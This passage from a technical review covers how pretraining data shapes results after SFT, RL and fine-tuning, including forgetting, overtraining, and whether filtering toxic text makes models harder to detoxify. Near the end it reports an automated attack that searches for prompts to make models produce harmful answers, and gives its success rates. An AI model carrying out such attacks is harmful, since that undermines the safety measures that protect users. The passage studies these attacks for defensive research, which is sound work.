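| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 | 63.4 | 78.2 | 77.5 |

The early advantage lasted through RL, after which the model trained on both sets averaged 56.7% on eight tests, compared with 37.9% for the baseline. This is a lead of about 19 percentage points, which the paper reports as 19%. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the paper's table shows scores of 39.6% and 14.2%, a gain of 25.4 points, although the paper reports a 39% improvement.

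The evidence that the advantage grew at each stage is weaker. On the four shared tests, the gap widened from 16.3 points to 17.5 and then 19.1. On the eight tests used after RL, it narrowed from 20.8 points after SFT to 18.7 after RL. RL changed the stronger model's average on those eight tests by only 0.3 points, so nearly all of the final difference was already present after SFT.

### Could more fine-tuning make up the difference?

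Akter and colleagues gave the baseline twice as much SFT data to see whether it could catch up. Its average rose to 34.0, still 3.3 points below that of the weakest model with reasoning data in its pretraining. They conclude that SFT can't replace early exposure to reasoning data.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The other models saw about 200 billion tokens of reasoning text during pretraining (20% of a trillion), and the baseline did not get an equal amount later. The experiment shows that doubling this SFT stage did not close the gap, but a much longer mid-training stage might have closed more of it.

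The choice of SFT data also had a large effect. The three models with reasoning data in pretraining averaged 45.0 after SFT on the high-quality set and 31.5 after SFT on the diverse set. On mathematics and science, they scored lower with the diverse set than the baseline did with the high-quality set, and on code they scored about the same. Anyone comparing pretraining corpora after post-training therefore needs a good SFT recipe, and ideally more than one.

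### A benefit that appeared only after fine-tuning

Adding the high-quality set to the diverse set changed the base model's average from 64.09 to 64.07. After identical SFT, the model trained on both sets led the model trained on the diverse set alone by 4.25 points and was ahead on all nine tests. The benchmarks used before and after SFT differed, but this doesn't explain the lead, because on the four tests they shared, the model trained on both sets went from 1.5 points behind to 2.4 points ahead.

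A standard ablation would have given no reason to include the high-quality set. A larger proxy model wouldn't have solved the problem, since these models already had 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens. A closer look at the base results would have given a hint, because the model trained on both sets was already 2.7 points ahead on code.

The base scores also understated the benefit of the high-quality set when it was the only reasoning data. The set raised the average by 2.3 points in the base model and by 7.4 after SFT. Repetition may partly explain the small initial gain. The set's solutions averaged over 10,000 tokens, which implies a total of roughly 12 billion tokens, so filling a fifth of the run would have taken about 17 passes over the set.

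The main weakness of this evidence is that SFT used the same high-quality set. The model trained on both sets had already seen its fine-tuning examples, which could account for some of its advantage. Fine-tuning on different solutions of similar quality would show how much of the advantage this explains. Akter and colleagues also trained only one model per mixture and didn't test whether the gains would persist after later fine-tuning on other tasks.

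### How a benefit can stay hidden

*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) gives a mathematical account of such delayed benefits. In its setup, a model is given pairs of inputs and outputs related by a linear rule and has to estimate the rule's coefficients. After pretraining, the model improves its estimate over k reasoning steps.

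The inputs vary along many directions, some of which are rare in pretraining. Let s be the variance along one direction in the pretraining data and δ the extra variance that a new task adds. On data like its pretraining data, the model makes almost no error in this direction, whether s is large or small. On the new task, each reasoning step multiplies the size of the error by about δ/s, so after k steps the error has changed by a factor of

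(δ/s)^k.

When δ = 0.5 and k = 3, the error shrinks to an eighth of its original size if pretraining covered the direction well (s = 1), but grows 125-fold if s = 0.1. With s = 0.1, training that scores only the final answer becomes unstable unless each update is about 10,000 times smaller. Two models could therefore do equally well on tests that resemble their pretraining data but differ greatly in how well they learn a new task.

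The theory fits the exposure experiment by Zhang and colleagues better than the delayed benefit that Akter and colleagues found. It predicts that poor coverage severely hinders training on final answers, but that SFT can partly correct poor coverage by supervising each step. The delayed benefit in the 8-billion-parameter models appeared after SFT.

The theory also simplifies RL considerably by treating it as ordinary regression on the final answer, without the sampling of answers that makes rare successes important. Javanmard and colleagues tested several predictions with a 9.5-million-parameter GPT-2 model, but they varied the post-training data, not the balance of the pretraining data.

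### Why the same RL works better on some models

Model families can respond very differently to similar RL. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that Alibaba's Qwen models improve far more than Meta's Llama models. They attribute the difference mainly to mid-training, which can make a model's training data more similar to the problems used in RL.

The best evidence cited comes from an experiment in which researchers mid-trained Llama models on structured reasoning text. RL then brought the models to a level comparable with stronger Qwen models. This makes it unlikely that Llama's architecture was the obstacle, although the amount of additional training may have helped as well as the choice of text. Akter and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which adding examples of useful reasoning habits to mid-training improved the results of RL.

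*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that base models already show behaviors such as backtracking and checking their work. One plausible explanation for the differences between model families is that some pretraining corpora make these behaviors common enough for RL to reinforce.

In their arithmetic experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared RL alone with a combination of mid-training and RL that used the same compute. Both trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and the combination scored 10.8 points higher on problems with 15 to 20. Using most of the compute for mid-training gave the best pass@1 on problems like those in training, while using most of it for RL worked better on harder ones.

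### When base scores predict the final ranking

Base-model results can be an excellent guide to performance after reasoning training when the corpus stays the same. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* tested this with chess, training models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games between human players. SFT then taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. In RL, the models solved puzzles and earned a reward only if every move was correct.

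For each model size, checkpoints with more pretraining were still stronger after SFT. Across 36 runs, models with lower pretraining loss also had higher pass@1 after RL. The rank correlation was −0.93 at the smallest amount of RL compute and −0.99 at the largest. The study summarises the results as

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C/C₀),

where R is pass@1 after RL, L is pretraining loss, C is RL compute and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The function g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It rises with the number of pretraining tokens T and, more weakly, with the number of parameters N. More pretraining therefore gave models both a better starting point and faster improvement.

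The formula was less accurate for models larger than those used to fit it. When the researchers fitted it without any of the 680-million-parameter runs, its typical error on those runs was 4.8 percentage points. Leaving out any one of the three smaller sizes instead gave errors of 1.3 to 1.7 points.

RL barely improved pass@16 in the larger chess models, and additional pretraining often improved it more. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes moved a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves that were already likely.

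A smaller experiment with mathematical text showed the same link between loss and results after RL. It used 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, taken at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of training on the same mixture. Loss predicted the results well in both experiments because the source of the text didn't change. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on different corpora can have equal loss but different abilities.

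A data ablation changes the corpus by design, so the chess result can't justify choosing data by base-model scores alone. In the experiments by Akter and colleagues, the base averages correctly ordered five of the six pairs formed by the four models, so those experiments don't show that such scores are useless. The exception was a near tie between the model trained on the diverse set and the one trained on both sets. Developers often face close decisions like this after they have removed the obviously bad options.

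Zhang and colleagues showed, using a model with only 100 million parameters, that the effect of RL depends on the data a model was trained on earlier. They could detect this stage-dependent effect because they continued training through RL. By their accounting, the RL stage used as much compute as pretraining on about 4.2 billion tokens, less than half of the 10 billion they had already used.

The small models could learn from RL because the problems came from an artificial world with a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens. A 100-million-parameter model trained on ordinary web text would probably solve too few mathematics problems to earn many rewards, whatever its corpus contained. Its scores would then be near zero, and even a test that included RL would miss the effect of the data.

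## Does pretraining data change how a model takes to fine-tuning?

Many developers fine-tune a base model on specialised text, such as clinical notes, legal filings or program code. The base model's scores before fine-tuning don't show how quickly it will learn the new material, how much it will forget, or how well it will retain the new skill after another round of training.

Loss can measure how much a model learns from fine-tuning, how much it forgets, and how much of the new skill it loses in later fine-tuning. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on clinical notes and a clinic later fine-tunes that model on billing records. In the first round, the fall in loss on clinical notes measures learning, and any rise in loss on general web text measures forgetting. In the second round, a rise in loss on clinical notes shows how much of the new skill the model has lost. Researchers call the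 ability to learn new material "plasticity" and severe forgetting "catastrophic forgetting".

Base-model loss can predict the results of fine-tuning less accurately than chance. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model with different objectives, source proportions and filters. Across all 1,225 pairs, the version with lower perplexity did better after fine-tuning only 33% to 38% of the time, depending on the task. The version that was more accurate at answering questions from retrieved documents before fine-tuning did better afterward 70% to 77% of the time. Some versions had learned to fill gaps in text, which probably raised their next-token perplexity without making them perform worse after fine-tuning. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using perplexity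 to compare training objectives than against using it to compare corpora.

### Mixing in the specialised data early

Teams with a small specialised dataset usually save it for fine-tuning. Researchers studying specialised pretraining tested mixing such a dataset into pretraining from the start as well. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, with between 0% and 5% of the text coming from a 300-million-token dataset of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs. They then fine-tuned each model on that dataset until its loss on held-out text stopped falling.

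| Domain | Reduction in loss after fine-tuning | Pretraining tokens saved | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 43% | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 36% | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 29% | 23% |

The third column shows how much less pretraining a model with early exposure needed to match the best result without it. On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model with early exposure beat a 3-billion-parameter model without it. Early exposure raised accuracy by up to 6 percentage points on competition mathematics and 4 on music theory. In tests on music with models of 300 million to 3 billion parameters, the benefit grew with model size.

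The models with and without early exposure to the specialised text had similar loss on general text before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the models without it forgot more, because they started with a higher loss on the specialised text and had to change more. They also overfitted sooner. A model that had already made 33 passes over the music data overfitted less during fine-tuning than one trained on it for the first time, perhaps because the general text mixed in with the music data had discouraged memorisation.

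The best share of specialised data in pretraining depends on the length of the run. For music, 10% worked best in runs of under 30 billion tokens, which repeated the music data up to 10 times. At 200 billion tokens, a 10% share repeated it 67 times and the model overfitted, so 2% to 5% worked better. Using a short ablation to set the share for a long run would therefore result in too much specialised data.

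Smaller datasets reach this limit sooner. With 3 million or 30 million tokens of music, the benefit shrank in longer runs and sometimes became a loss. For the 30-million-token set, adding the music only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining, at a 1% share, worked better and gave about 7 passes over the data. The same schedule gave 67 passes over the 3-million-token set, and the model still overfitted.

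Early exposure also helps more when the general corpus has little similar text. In an English-to-Japanese translation test with 160-million-parameter models, cutting the share of Japanese in the general corpus from 10% to 0.1% raised the benefit from about 2% to 5%.

Developers who can't change the pretraining corpus can mix general text into fine-tuning instead, a method called replay. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay improved performance on the new task and reduced forgetting. With 150-million-parameter models, it helped as much as having up to 1.87 times as much specialised data. Replay no longer helped when 75% of the specialised data had already appeared in pretraining. Replay also raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on Basque questions by 2%. But in the music experiments, replaying 10% or 20% general text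 did not close the gap with early exposure.

### Does the new skill survive more training?

Early exposure to a dataset can have a benefit that even a test after fine-tuning would miss. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, adding anywhere from none to all of a music dataset. They then trained each model on the full music dataset until its loss stopped improving, and finally fine-tuned it on chemistry.

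All the models had nearly the same loss on music after the music stage, but those with more early exposure had lower loss on music after the chemistry stage. Feng and colleagues found the same advantage in other sequences involving music, chemistry and instruction following, and in 1-billion-parameter models.

The models with early exposure had seen more music in total, which could explain the result. So Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every model made exactly one pass over the music data, split between pretraining and the music stage. Keeping all the music data for the music stage gave the lowest loss right after that stage. But putting some of it into pretraining gave the lowest loss after the chemistry stage, which shows that timing matters as well as amount.

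Their explanation comes from a network with two linear layers. In a simplified version, the strength of a feature is the product of two weights, w₁w₂, and training reduces (w₁w₂ − a)², where a is the strength that the task requires. The gradient that updates w₁ is

2(w₁w₂ − a)w₂,

and the gradient for w₂ has the same form with w₁ at the end. If both weights are zero, neither can change, so training can't create the feature.

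Suppose music has a feature of its own with strength β. If music makes up a share α of the pretraining text, the feature's effective strength is αβ, which is zero without music but can be enough for the network to learn the feature even when α is small. Fine-tuning on music can then build on that feature, and later training on chemistry leaves it intact because chemistry text never activates it. Without the feature, fine-tuning on music has to alter features that other tasks also use, and the chemistry training overwrites those changes.

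By the theorem, the network with early exposure forgets no more than the network without it. Weights in a real language model are rarely exactly zero, so the theorem makes the explanation plausible but doesn't predict the size of the effect. Feng and colleagues measured only loss and did not test reinforcement learning.

### The order of the data

Two models can also respond differently to fine-tuning because they saw similar data in a different order. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) trained two-layer networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. The networks had to work out which from earlier examples. One group saw the two tasks equally often throughout. The other started with 90% copy-last examples and moved gradually to an even split.

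Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks to refuse one task and continue doing the other. Networks trained on the even mixture, which had learned both tasks together, often refused the other task too, a simple form of over-refusal. Networks that had learned one task first did so much less often, because they had learned largely separate mechanisms for the two tasks. Disabling their second attention layer reduced accuracy to 2% on copy-first but left it at 99% on copy-last. In the even-mixture networks, it reduced accuracy to about 50% on both tasks.

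The gradual schedule averaged about 70% copy-last examples, so this experiment changed the proportions as well as the order. Only 22 of the 100 networks trained on the even mixture learned both tasks well, and the refusal comparison used only those 22.

A second experiment kept the proportions closer between two groups of networks. The networks learned from short profiles that either followed or broke rules, such as that anyone named Bob must be a builder. The share of rule-breaking profiles rose from 5% to 80% for one group and stayed at 40% for the other. After fine-tuning on rule-following profiles, both groups wrote almost no violations when generating freely. But when a prompt directly triggered a rule, the group that started with mostly rule-following profiles was less likely to break it. It is unknown whether the order of training data has similar effects in large language models,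 which learn many overlapping tasks at once.

### When longer pretraining makes the final model worse

More pretraining can improve a base model and still make the fine-tuned model worse. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC. It performed at the level of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

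They propose that longer pretraining makes a model's abilities more sensitive to changes in its parameters. When they added random noise of a fixed size to small models, those with more pretraining lost more. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate forgetting as

increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½d²κ,

where d is the distance that fine-tuning moves the parameters and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction, often called sharpness. Suppose extra pretraining lowers a model's loss from 3.50 to 3.45 but doubles κ. If fine-tuning adds 0.08 to the first loss, moving the parameters by the same distance adds 0.16 to the second. The model that started ahead then finishes behind, at 3.61 compared with 3.58.

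An ordinary ablation would rank these checkpoints wrongly because it tests them before fine-tuning. Adding fine-tuning to a short run might not help, because the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter and the example proxy trained on only 25.

### Tokens or training settings?

The OLMo-1B checkpoints also differed in learning rate, which fell as pretraining went on. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this decay is the main cause. In models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In the smaller model, forgetting increased at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

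Learning-rate decay probably isn't the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues also trained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, decaying the learning rate to zero in every run. Longer runs still produced more fragile models. Watts and colleagues found the same with a standard optimiser. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so these experiments don't fully separate the effect of longer training from that of learning-rate decay.

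Choosing a better learning rate for fine-tuning can reduce forgetting but doesn't always prevent it. Rofin and colleagues found that lower rates caused less forgetting even when models reached the same training loss on the new task. But a very low rate can prevent a model from learning the task well. When Springer and colleagues chose the best rate for each new task, longer pretraining still eventually worsened loss on general text for four of six tasks. It worsened performance on the new task for only two, so overtraining seems to be more a problem of forgetting than of lost plasticity.

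Models pretrained with different settings can also change rank after fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono et al., 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained without learning-rate decay scored 0.8 points below the best model trained with decay. After supervised fine-tuning, with the learning rate tuned for each model, it led by 1.1 points. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt et al., 2026) reports a similar reversal for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter. A weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest base loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

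These experiments varied the amount of text or the training settings, but not the corpus. They show that a base model's scores can mislead, but they don't show that one web corpus makes a model more fragile than another.

### More fine-tuning data and larger models

More fine-tuning data improves the skill it teaches but can weaken others. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) increased the number of mathematics examples used to fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter model from 50,000 to 400,000. Mathematics scores kept rising, while scores on other kinds of reasoning fluctuated and sometimes fell. Repeating the same 100,000 examples improved mathematics scores for up to about eight passes, but scores on other reasoning were highest after two to four.

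Qi and colleagues also completed the learning-rate decay in every pretraining run. For 1-billion-parameter models, pretraining beyond 80 billion tokens brought little further improvement after SFT and RL, and some scores outside mathematics fell after 160 billion. This effect is weaker than the decline in OLMo-1B, but it doesn't depend on comparing unfinished runs.

Springer and colleagues found no catastrophic overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, so a larger model might still show the effect after a longer run.

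### Which effects can small models reveal?

Researchers found most of these effects in models much cheaper than the example proxy, which costs 1.5e20 FLOPs to pretrain:

| Finding | Small test | Pretraining FLOPs | Largest model with a similar result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early specialised data improves fine-tuning | 160 million parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.9e19 | 3 billion |
| Early exposure helps a skill survive later training | 135 million parameters, 10 billion tokens | 8.1e18 | 1 billion |
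| Replay improves the new task | 150 million parameters, 4 billion tokens | 3.6e18 | 8 billion |
| Longer pretraining can worsen the fine-tuned model | 30 million parameters, 128 billion tokens | 2.3e19 | 1 billion |

For the last test, a tiny model can reach more than 4,000 tokens per parameter with about 15% of the proxy's compute. The experiments on data order used even less compute, but their largest networks had only four layers.

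Short pretraining runs can still be misleading about the effect of model size. Qi and colleagues applied the same SFT on mathematics to a 1-billion-parameter model and a 4-billion-parameter model. When both had been pretrained on 80 billion tokens, the smaller model scored 12.1% and the larger one 11.3%. With 160 billion tokens, the scores were 12.8% and 22.0%.

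## Does removing toxic text make a model harder to detoxify?

A model trained on a corpus without insults and threats writes less abuse, but it may also be worse at recognising abuse. If it can't clearly distinguish toxic answers from harmless ones, post-training may be less effective at steering it away from the toxic ones. The model could then end up more toxic after post-training than one trained on the unfiltered corpus, even though it was less toxic before.

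### How toxicity scores work

Most research on this question measures toxicity with Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit built for moderating online comments. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) calls it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. Human raters marked comments as toxic if they were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion, and a classifier learned to predict those ratings. The classifier gives each text a score from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the text is toxic, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the text is more severely toxic.

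Developers can use these scores to filter a corpus, and researchers use them to measure how much toxic text a model produces. The researchers give the model the beginnings of passages and score its continuations. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) introduced a standard set of 100,000 such prompts. One common measure is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scores above 0.5. This share can be high even when toxic output is rare. If each continuation had a 5% chance of being toxic, the share would be 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%.

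The scorer makes systematic mistakes. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared its scores with human ratings. The two generally agreed about which models were more toxic, but people judged most of the high-scoring continuations from strongly detoxified models harmless. Many of these false alarms mentioned an identity group. In the model trained on the most strictly filtered text, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

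Jigsaw can also change the classifier, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service's last day is 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat these measurements with the original tool.

### What a toxicity filter does to a model

*RealToxicityPrompts* found that further training on cleaner text made models less toxic when they generated text without a prompt, but that prompts could still lead to toxic continuations. The paper asked whether a model can ever fully "forget" the toxic text in its pretraining data. Filtering out that text before pretraining seemed an obvious alternative.

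Welbl and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 with toxic documents filtered out. Their strictest filter removed every document with a toxicity score above 0.05, leaving 22% of the corpus. The share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 87% to 41%. But loss rose by 7% on the least toxic test documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. A toxicity detector built on the model's internal activations also got worse. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

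Filtering the output instead of the corpus worked better. When the model trained on unfiltered data wrote up to four continuations and a separate classifier chose an acceptable one, the share of toxic prompts that led to toxic output fell to 31%. This method takes more computation for each answer.

Longpre and colleagues measured both abilities in their 1.5-billion-parameter models. To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of offensive text and measured how reliably it ranked toxic examples above harmless ones. To test production, they scored the toxicity of each model's continuations without fine-tuning. The table shows percentage changes relative to a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

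| Corpus and filter | Data kept | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, scores above 0.9 removed | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| C4, scores above 0.5 removed | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| C4, scores above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| C4, least toxic documents removed | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| The Pile, scores above 0.3 removed | 60.1% | −2.7% | −31.1% |
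| C4, strictest quality filter | 45.6% | +1.8% | +9.6% |

Toxicity filtering reduced the models' ability both to generate toxic text and to recognize it, while quality filtering increased both. (The figures in one of the paper's tables show that quality filtering raised recognition at all but the mildest setting, although the caption says it lowered recognition.) Books may partly explain the increases, because they score high on quality but contain more profanity and sexual content than most other sources. Removing books from the Pile reduced toxic output by 6.2% and recognition by 1.3%. But removing the highest-quality text from C4 also increased toxic output, so quality alone can't explain the pattern.

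The changes in production are large, but Perspective both selected the text to remove and scored the results, so any bias it has affects both steps. The changes in recognition are much less certain, because Longpre and colleagues trained each model once and their two baselines for unfiltered C4 differ by almost 2 points on one recognition test. Only the 5.2% drop clearly exceeds that difference, and most of it comes from one dataset of posts written to fool classifiers. On ToxiGen, a dataset of subtly toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, recognition fell by less than a point.

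Longpre and colleagues nevertheless advised developers to preserve a model's ability to recognize toxic text during pretraining and reduce its toxic output afterwards. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) had found that a toxic corpus can help reduce toxic output. Neither paper showed what happens when models pretrained with different amounts of toxic text go through the same post-training.

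### Adding 4chan to the corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, and the total training data ranged from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models with different random seeds for each mixture.

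The base models did about equally well on ordinary benchmarks. Average accuracy on eight of them, including HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and ARC, stayed between 51% and 52% at every 4chan share. In a separate comparison at equal training length, MMLU accuracy ranged from 31.2% to 32.8%.

Li and colleagues then applied several detoxification methods: a prompt asking for respectful output, SFT on general instruction data, DPO on general preference data, and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations during generation without changing its parameters.

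To steer a model, they first recorded the activations of its attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens, while it read toxic and harmless statements. For each head, they trained a simple linear classifier to separate the two kinds of statement. The classifier gives a direction v in which activations move as text becomes more toxic. During writing, they shifted the activations a of the 30 selected heads the other way. In simplified form,

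a′ = a − αv,

where α is the strength of the intervention. They used strengths of 4, 8 and 12, called weak, medium and strong below.

The next table compares models trained on 0% and 10% 4chan text. Perspective scored the toxicity of their continuations from 0 to 100, using 3,000 prompts from each dataset. The last two columns give loss on general web text, which shows how much each method damages the model's ordinary abilities.

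| Method | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
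| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The base model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, but less toxic after both were detoxified, whichever method was used. On ToxiGen, it scored 8.1 points worse than the clean model before detoxification, 1.7 points better after SFT, and 11.4 points better after DPO.

An ordinary ablation would have missed this stage-dependent effect because of what it measures. Finding it required post-training but not a larger proxy, since the longest of these runs used about 1.5e20 FLOPs, the same as the example proxy. The usual benchmarks would have shown a tie, and the base model's toxicity scores would have favoured the corpus that did worse after detoxification. Even a test that continued through SFT would have shown only a small gap.

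The benefit didn't keep growing with the amount of toxic text. Under steering, toxicity was lowest with 10% 4chan and rose beyond that, although it stayed below the clean model's. After SFT and DPO, toxicity on ToxiGen was lowest with 15% 4chan. After DPO, it rose from 26.9 at 15% to 29.3 at 20%. The best share therefore depends on the method and the test. Li and colleagues recommend finding it by experiment and warn against using 25%, which they included only to make sure they passed the optimum.

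### Why toxic text might make toxicity easier to remove

Li and colleagues explain the result through entanglement. A network can represent a feature of text, such as toxicity, as a direction in the space of its activations. If it has more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature,

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i,

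where each v is a direction of length 1. Two directions at right angles have an overlap of 0, and two that coincide have an overlap of 1. Steering by 10 units along a toxicity direction with an overlap of 0.8 also moves the other feature by 8 units. With an overlap of 0.2, it moves the other feature by only 2. If a filtered corpus contains few toxic examples, the model may never give toxicity a direction of its own, and steering would then disturb unrelated abilities.

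They tested the idea in a tiny transformer with four dimensions and twelve features. The features were short repeating sequences from three artificial sources, four from each. With N features in M dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

√((N − M)/((N − 1)M)),

which is 0.43 here. One source supplied less training data than the other two. As its share increased, the entanglement of its features fell towards the average for the rest, about 0.8.

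In the Olmo models, Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of the linear classifiers on each attention head. Average accuracy was about 1 point higher with 25% 4chan data than with none, and more heads reached high accuracy. This supports the idea that toxic data improves a model's internal representation of toxicity, but classifier accuracy doesn't measure how much that representation overlaps with other features.

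Strong steering raised the loss of the model trained with 4chan by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. This doesn't fit the explanation neatly, because steering at a given strength should do less damage if the toxicity direction overlaps less with others. But it doesn't refute the explanation, since the same value of α may not disturb both models equally. The practical advantage of training with 4chan is that the model needed weaker steering to reach low toxicity.

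### How far the result can be trusted

The 10% model's advantage over the clean model at equal loss depends on the test. On ToxiGen it is large. The 10% model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and its loss was much lower. On RealToxicityPrompts the advantage disappears at higher steering strengths. The 10% model scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, and the clean model scored 13.3 at a loss of 2.88 with strong steering. The DPO result is more convincing because the models differ greatly in toxicity on both tests but have almost the same loss.

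The gain after SFT is small by comparison. The SFT data came from general instruction and code collections, so it may have contained little that was relevant to toxicity. Each mixture had two pretraining seeds, so a gap of under 2 points on ToxiGen could also be partly chance, though SFT lowered toxicity at every 4chan share on both tests relative to the clean model.

All the toxicity scores come from Perspective, which Welbl and colleagues found least reliable for strongly detoxified models. A loss of 3.23 suggests that strong steering seriously damages the text, and damaged text might get a low toxicity score without being useful. Human ratings of both toxicity and quality would show how much of the improvement is real.

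4chan is also an extreme source. Its posts differ from C4 in subject, format and tone as well as toxicity, so a model could learn a direction for "forum argument" that happens to work for steering. Adding the same amount of polite forum discussion would test this. Developers who filter web pages face a different choice, because the pages above the toxicity threshold include news reports, novels and pages wrongly flagged as toxic. The experiment shows that removing toxic text can make a briefly trained 1-billion-parameter model harder to detoxify. A large model trained on trillions of tokens might not benefit from more 4chan data, since even a filtered corpus of that size might contain enough toxic text to learn from.

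Li and colleagues also tested the models against an automated attack that searches for prompts to make a model produce harmful answers. Without steering, the attack worked on 80% of 200 requests for the clean model and 82% for the model trained with 4chan data. With strong steering, it worked on 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. The 7.5-point difference with steering is about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

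### Similar and contrary results

The nearest independent support comes from Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on a raw corpus and another on only the text that their safety classifiers rated completely safe. They then instruction-tuned both models on data that included examples of refusing harmful requests, and fine-tuned them on school mathematics. After the mathematics fine-tuning, the model trained on the raw corpus complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model trained only on safe text complied with 43.8%. The models' benchmark averages were 42.8% and 42.7%, respectively.

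Maini and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests, not toxic language, and a 5-point gap without repeated runs is modest evidence. But the timing resembles the earlier result. The models they tested complied with almost no harmful requests immediately after safety tuning, and clear differences appeared only after the mathematics training, so an ablation that stopped at safety tuning could have missed them.

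Filtering doesn't always make a model harder to control. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of 1.8-billion-parameter models, then trained the models to refuse medical questions but answer others. When they removed whole documents, the model refused general questions almost as often as medical ones. When they replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder, the model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of general questions.

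Rathi and Radford argue that this is compatible with the findings on toxicity. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to detect unfamiliar vocabulary. Toxic language mostly consists of words that also appear in harmless text, so a model has to learn how people use them to hurt others. In support, they found that models trained on filtered text could still distinguish medical text from other text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) similarly distinguishes toxicity from hazardous technical knowledge, which filtering can suppress more durably.

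### Keeping toxic text and labelling it

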